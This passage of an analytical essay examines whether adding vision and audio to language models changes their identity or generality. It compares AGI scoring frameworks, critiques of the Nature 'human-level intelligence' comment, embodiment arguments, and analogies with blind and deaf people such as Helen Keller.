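Here θ₀ is the original model's weights, the θᵢ are the extended models' weights, and the αs set how much each extended model counts. The averaged model scored 58.1 per cent on following instructions, compared with 48.6 for Qwen2-VL, and almost exactly matched the original model. In mathematics it scored 57.0, compared with Qwen2-VL's 49.8. It scored 1.3 points lower than Qwen2-VL on a picture test and 1.8 points lower on a video test. Averaging required no further training, but the models must share an architecture and the original weights must still be available.

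### Whether the extended model is the same model

Qwen3-Omni's Thinker began as Qwen3, but the second stage of training changed its weights. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, that made it a different model, so its success with pictures shows only what Qwen3 could become with further training.

A defender may find this too strict. Learning to read changes a child's brain, but we still consider her the same child, partly because she keeps most of her memories and skills. By that standard, what a model retains matters more than how far its weights have moved. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL's weights had moved about ten times as far from the original model as LLaVA-OneVision's, yet Qwen2-VL retained far more of its mathematical ability.

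Because models can be copied, it is hard to claim that a language model remains the same model after developers add images or sound. Qwen2's original weights still exist, and developers have built several models from them. These models differ from one another, so they can't all be the same model as Qwen2. It is more accurate to call them descendants. A defender can then claim that a model has descendants that can process images without claiming that the model itself can.

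To show that a language model can learn to recognise pictures, a defender needs only a model built from it that recognises them, even if the new model can no longer do algebra. To support a claim about generality, the new model must also keep the old abilities. A pianist who takes up the organ and can no longer play the piano has learned something, but she has not become a more versatile musician.

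The defender can reply that the pianist has no spare copy of herself, but engineers can keep the old model, sending typed questions to it and pictures to the new one. This works as long as each task needs only one of the models. A photograph of a geometry problem requires both perception and mathematics, so the new model must either have kept its mathematical ability or describe the diagram in words to the old one, in which case it is a converter again.

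Scores vary even when nothing important has changed, so a defender could state in advance how much loss is acceptable instead of requiring every score to stay exactly the same. If the limit were an average loss of one point on written tests, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash would meet it and the released Qwen3-Omni would not. An average can hide a serious loss, such as the 14 points on logic puzzles, so the limit should also apply to each important skill separately.

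## Whether general intelligence requires sight and hearing

A model that gains sight and hearing without losing its old skills becomes more versatile, but it may already have been general. Researchers trying to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) disagree about whether it requires these senses, and they have reached very different conclusions about the same models.

### Ten domains of equal weight

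The most detailed scoring system comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten domains is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

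| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores measure demonstrated ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no visual points because the version they scored could not perceive or produce images, and they did not credit it with the abilities of GPT-4V, its multimodal version. GPT-5 received two of the four points for perceiving images and two of the three for producing them. It received none for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat pattern would not fold into a cube. It received full marks for transcribing speech but none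 for rhythm or musical judgment.

The choice of senses is partly arbitrary. The underlying psychological model has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, because they wanted to measure what a mind can do rather than how good its sensors or limbs are. But a text-only model also lacks a sensor when it cannot see. Visual reasoning is easier to justify as an ability of the mind, since people can solve spatial problems by touch or in their heads, but it is worth only two of the ten visual points. Another three points are for producing images and short videos, which few well-educated adults could do to the standard of the examples.

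In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model* still used the published scores in November. The table describes models that GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals have since overtaken.

### GPT-5's score without the sensory domains

Excluding visual and auditory processing raises GPT-5's score from 57 to 59 per cent (47 of 80 points). The increase is small because GPT-5 did about as well on the sensory tests as on the others. GPT-4's score rises more, from 27 to 34 per cent.

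But the senses also affect scores in other domains. Eight of the ten points for working memory require sounds, images or a combination of modalities, and GPT-5 earned only two of the eight. Leaving these out as well gives it 45 points out of 72, or 62.5 per cent. By the same count, a text-only model perfect at everything else could earn only about 72 points. The exact maximum depends on how strictly a tester reads the rules. For example, remembering the layout of a room counts as visual working memory, but a tester can describe the room in words. Other items would lower the maximum, such as a speed test where the model must pick the angriest of several voices.

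A text-only model can't be AGI under this definition, however good it is at everything else. That follows from the choice of domains, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

"A Definition of AGI" also warns that the total score can mislead. A system with 90 points out of 100 but none for storing long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia, so the paper recommends publishing the whole profile. It calls strengths that hide a weakness "capability contortions." For example, a developer can put weeks of notes into a very long prompt because the model stores nothing from one day to the next, but this takes more and more computation and eventually fails. The paper's examples concern memory, but a language model that reads transcripts instead of listening also fits the description, because it seems to understand speech until an answer depends on the speaker's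 tone.

### A measure that penalises uneven abilities

In an ordinary average, ten points for mathematics make up for a zero in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here *sᵢ* is the score in domain *i*, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of domains. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest domains count for more. A system that scores 1 in one domain and 0.25 in another has an ordinary average of 0.625, a geometric mean of 0.5 (the limit as *p* approaches 0) and a harmonic mean of 0.4 (when *p* is −1). Fourati's final measure is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

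On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58 for GPT-5, a point higher than the total above.) Leaving out the two sensory domains would lower GPT-5's score to about 23, because the zero for storing memories would be one of eight scores instead of one of ten. Memory is therefore the main reason for GPT-5's low result, and Fourati found that raising the memory storage score from 0 to 30 per cent would improve the result substantially.

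The size of the penalty depends on what number replaces a score of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one-millionth. With one-hundredth instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 per cent rather than 16. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, 10 and 18 per cent for two versions, are closer to 24 than to 58. But there's no particular reason percentages on such different scales should agree, and ARC-AGI-2 does not test hearing or memory over several days.

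### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that current language models have general intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

Chen and colleagues rely on accumulated evidence, because they think people judge one another's intelligence the same way. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third includes making revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers,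 and that few people reach the third. They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either.

A passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. It argues that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. It adds that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

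These examples are better evidence about movement than about the senses. Hawking lost most of his ability to move and speak, but he could see and hear. The alien communicating by radio may have excellent eyesight, and the brain in the vat may remember a life outside it. A more relevant argument in the comment is that language compresses much of what people have learned about the world, and that models can use that knowledge in work that is not purely linguistic, such as suggesting experiments in biology.

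The philosopher Daniel Story, replying on Daily Nous, found the charge of bias puzzling because the comment's definition refers to what humans can do. If controlling a body is one of the core cognitive abilities, an alien without a body might be intelligent but would not meet that definition. Another reader, Will Conner, thought the comment left out the main reason for requiring a body, that an intelligent system has to act, receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt. He also complained that the authors moved from "intelligent" to "generally intelligent" without argument. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly objects that they switch from general intelligence to the term AGI.

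Some objections have nothing to do with bodies or senses. The philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that an enormous table could store a good answer to every possible typed question without being intelligent. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers. If he is right, adding a camera would not resolve the objection, because a still larger table could store an answer for every possible picture.

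*Nature* also published replies. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the comment confuses high test scores with real-world flexibility. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. People built the models and know that they work by predicting tokens, and he thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without intelligence. But this explanation is too general to show why a model solved one geometry problem and failed another. And if a known mechanism ruled out intelligence, a complete science of the brain would seem to rule it out in people too. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from people, so their intelligence needs no further proof.

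Academic readers disagreed about the senses more directly in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One cited the statistician Gary Smith, who had asked models to draw a possum with a given number of body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but put labels on the wrong parts, so that "ear" might point to a foot. This reader blamed a lack of experience, since any child knows where an animal's ears are. Another thought the cause was probably poor engineering, because developers had "bolted on" vision by training a thin adapter for an existing image network. That reader expected models to pass the test within one to three years. If better-integrated training fixes the labels, the second explanation will look more likely, because the models will still have no experience of possums outside their data.

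### "Potential" in *Levels of AGI*

*Position*, the 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues that proposed "Levels of AGI", argues that definitions of AGI should focus on "potential, not deployment". A company might, for legal or safety reasons, withhold a system that can do a job, and Morris and colleagues do not want that decision to affect the system's rating. Defenders of text-only models may cite this principle, but it is meant for systems that can already do the job.

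"Levels of AGI" uses "potential" to mean ability that a system has demonstrated in tests, whether or not anyone uses it in practice, and not what the system could learn if engineers added an encoder and trained it on captioned pictures. The paper comes closest to counting latent ability when it discusses DALL-E 2, an image generator. It estimates that DALL-E 2 performs at the "Expert" level but says that ordinary users might get only "Competent" results because writing good prompts is too difficult. Potential in this sense therefore includes what a system can do with a better prompt, but not what it could do after further training.

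Other parts of the proposal help the defender more. Morris and colleagues do not require physical abilities, though they say these increase generality. They do require a system to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. To count as "Competent AGI", it must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They expect the eventual pass mark to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, so a text-only model could qualify if visual and auditory tasks made up a small enough share of the test, but they did not list the tasks. They also say one can show a system is not AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Describing a photograph is an obvious example, so their proposal doesn't clearly settle the case of a text-only model.

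Morris and colleagues rated the models of September 2023, including ChatGPT, as "Emerging AGI", the lowest of the five AI levels. In the same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that generality had "already been achieved". Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if a model is often wrong. Both sides largely agreed about what these models could do.

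A later Google DeepMind framework deals with the senses more explicitly. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list perception as one of ten faculties, but note in a footnote that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently. They expect each extra modality to bring some benefit, and they treat text as a modality of its own. People can take in text only through another sense, such as sight or, with braille, touch, whereas a language model receives it directly. Burnell and colleagues think an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

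They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because human brains have specialised modules too. An image converter that comes with the system would therefore count towards its score. They acknowledge that it is awkward for a model's measured intelligence to depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They suggest that people who take the same tests should at least have the same tools.

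### Joining modalities or interacting with the world

In an essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel rejects the other proposals' assumption that a system becomes more general as developers add modalities. He argues that physical problems, such as sweeping a floor, can't be solved with symbols alone. He contrasts them with the board game Othello, which two people can play with pen and paper because it consists entirely of symbols.

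One of Spiegel's objections to joining modalities concerns the vectors that connect them. Developers have often trained networks to give matching pictures and sentences similar vectors. But a picture has many correct captions, from "a dog" to a full account of the scene, and a robot can carry out one instruction with many different movements. Newer methods don't force close matches, but he argues that each modality's output network still has to supply details that the shared vector omits, so a concept may mean different things in different modalities.

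He also thinks the division between text and images is unnatural, because people use the same eyes for print, traffic signs and paintings. He attributes models' difficulty counting the letters in a word partly to their inability to see what they write. That example is weaker now that Hendrycks and colleagues have given GPT-5 full marks for its knowledge of letters.

Spiegel proposes one perception system for text, pictures and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. Specialised processing for each modality would then develop as the system interacted with its environment. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports a related argument by a team of neuroscientists in the journal *Neuron* that AI needs a sense of embodiment to reason better and be safer.

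The experiments on joint training give Spiegel's argument mixed support. The model that could draw yellow objects but not answer questions about yellow seems to have had the kind of fragmented concept he describes, although its practice at drawing helped it learn the answers later. His emphasis on interaction fits the results for GEA, the robot agent that improved by learning from its own attempts. But GEA's developers started from an existing multimodal model, the kind of system Spiegel wants to replace.

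Spiegel's argument offers little support for critics whose only objection is that a model needs its images reformatted. If Spiegel is right, a text-only model would still not be general after engineers gave it excellent vision.

### The comparison with blind and deaf people

People born blind or deaf are no less generally intelligent than others, so a text-only model's lack of sight or hearing cannot by itself show that it lacks general intelligence. The comparison also points to a problem with the scoring systems, which the table applies to two imaginary cases. For simplicity, the table assumes that a missing sense affects only its own domain.

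| Case | Ordinary average (%) | Fourati's measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A blind adult with full marks in the other nine domains | 90 | 38 |
| A text-only model with full marks in the other eight domains | 80 | 28 |

A measure that gives a brilliant blind person 38 per cent does not measure general intelligence in the usual sense. When psychologists test blind adults, they commonly leave out the visual tasks and score the rest. Leaving out the sensory domains for a text-only model seems fair too, though GPT-4 would still not have counted as general, since it scored only 34 per cent without them.

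Helen Keller is an even better example for the defender, because she needed other people to put language into a form she could perceive. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months, and her teacher, Anne Sullivan, later spelled words into her hand. Keller earned a university degree and wrote several books. Nobody thinks she lacked general intelligence because she needed this help. A critic who holds that any need for reformatted input disqualifies a model would have to explain why the same need did not disqualify Keller.

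There is also some evidence that language models do not need senses to think. When the Qwen team trained comparable models with and without images and sound, adding them did not measurably improve language ability. If models needed senses to think, we would expect their written reasoning to improve markedly once they could see and hear. But the result doesn't show that thought can arise without anyone's sensory experience, because people who could see and hear wrote most of the text the models learned from.

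The comparison is weaker for how people learn. Keller could see and hear for more than a year, and afterwards she still had touch, taste, smell and a body she could move. Big Think recounts how she grasped the word "water" when she connected it with the cool liquid running over her hand. A text-only model has no such experience to connect with any word. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* adds that children begin to learn through touch, movement, imitation and attention shared with others, and a child who is blind or deaf has most of these. People who lack a sense therefore can't show what a mind with no senses could learn. However, Big Think points out that many words refer to nothing anyone can see or touch, so physical experience cannot be the only source of meaning.

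Keller also needed far less help than a language model does. Sullivan supplied a new format and patient teaching, but Keller soon began to ask for the names of things herself. Engineers typically add vision to a language model by training it on millions of captioned pictures that they have chosen. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, that difference counts heavily against the model.

If someone asks a blind woman what is in a photograph, she will say that she can't see it, and may ask for a description. When researchers asked GPT-5 about a picture they had not supplied, it named an object anyway. Morris and colleagues' requirement that a system know when to ask for help is therefore a better test of generality than the number of senses it has.

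A blind person can be expected to reason about space, though not to describe a photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, ask whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. A blind person who knows the kitchen can answer this, and a text-only model should be able to answer it from a written description of the room. A fair test of such a model would leave out the photographs but keep spatial questions like this one.
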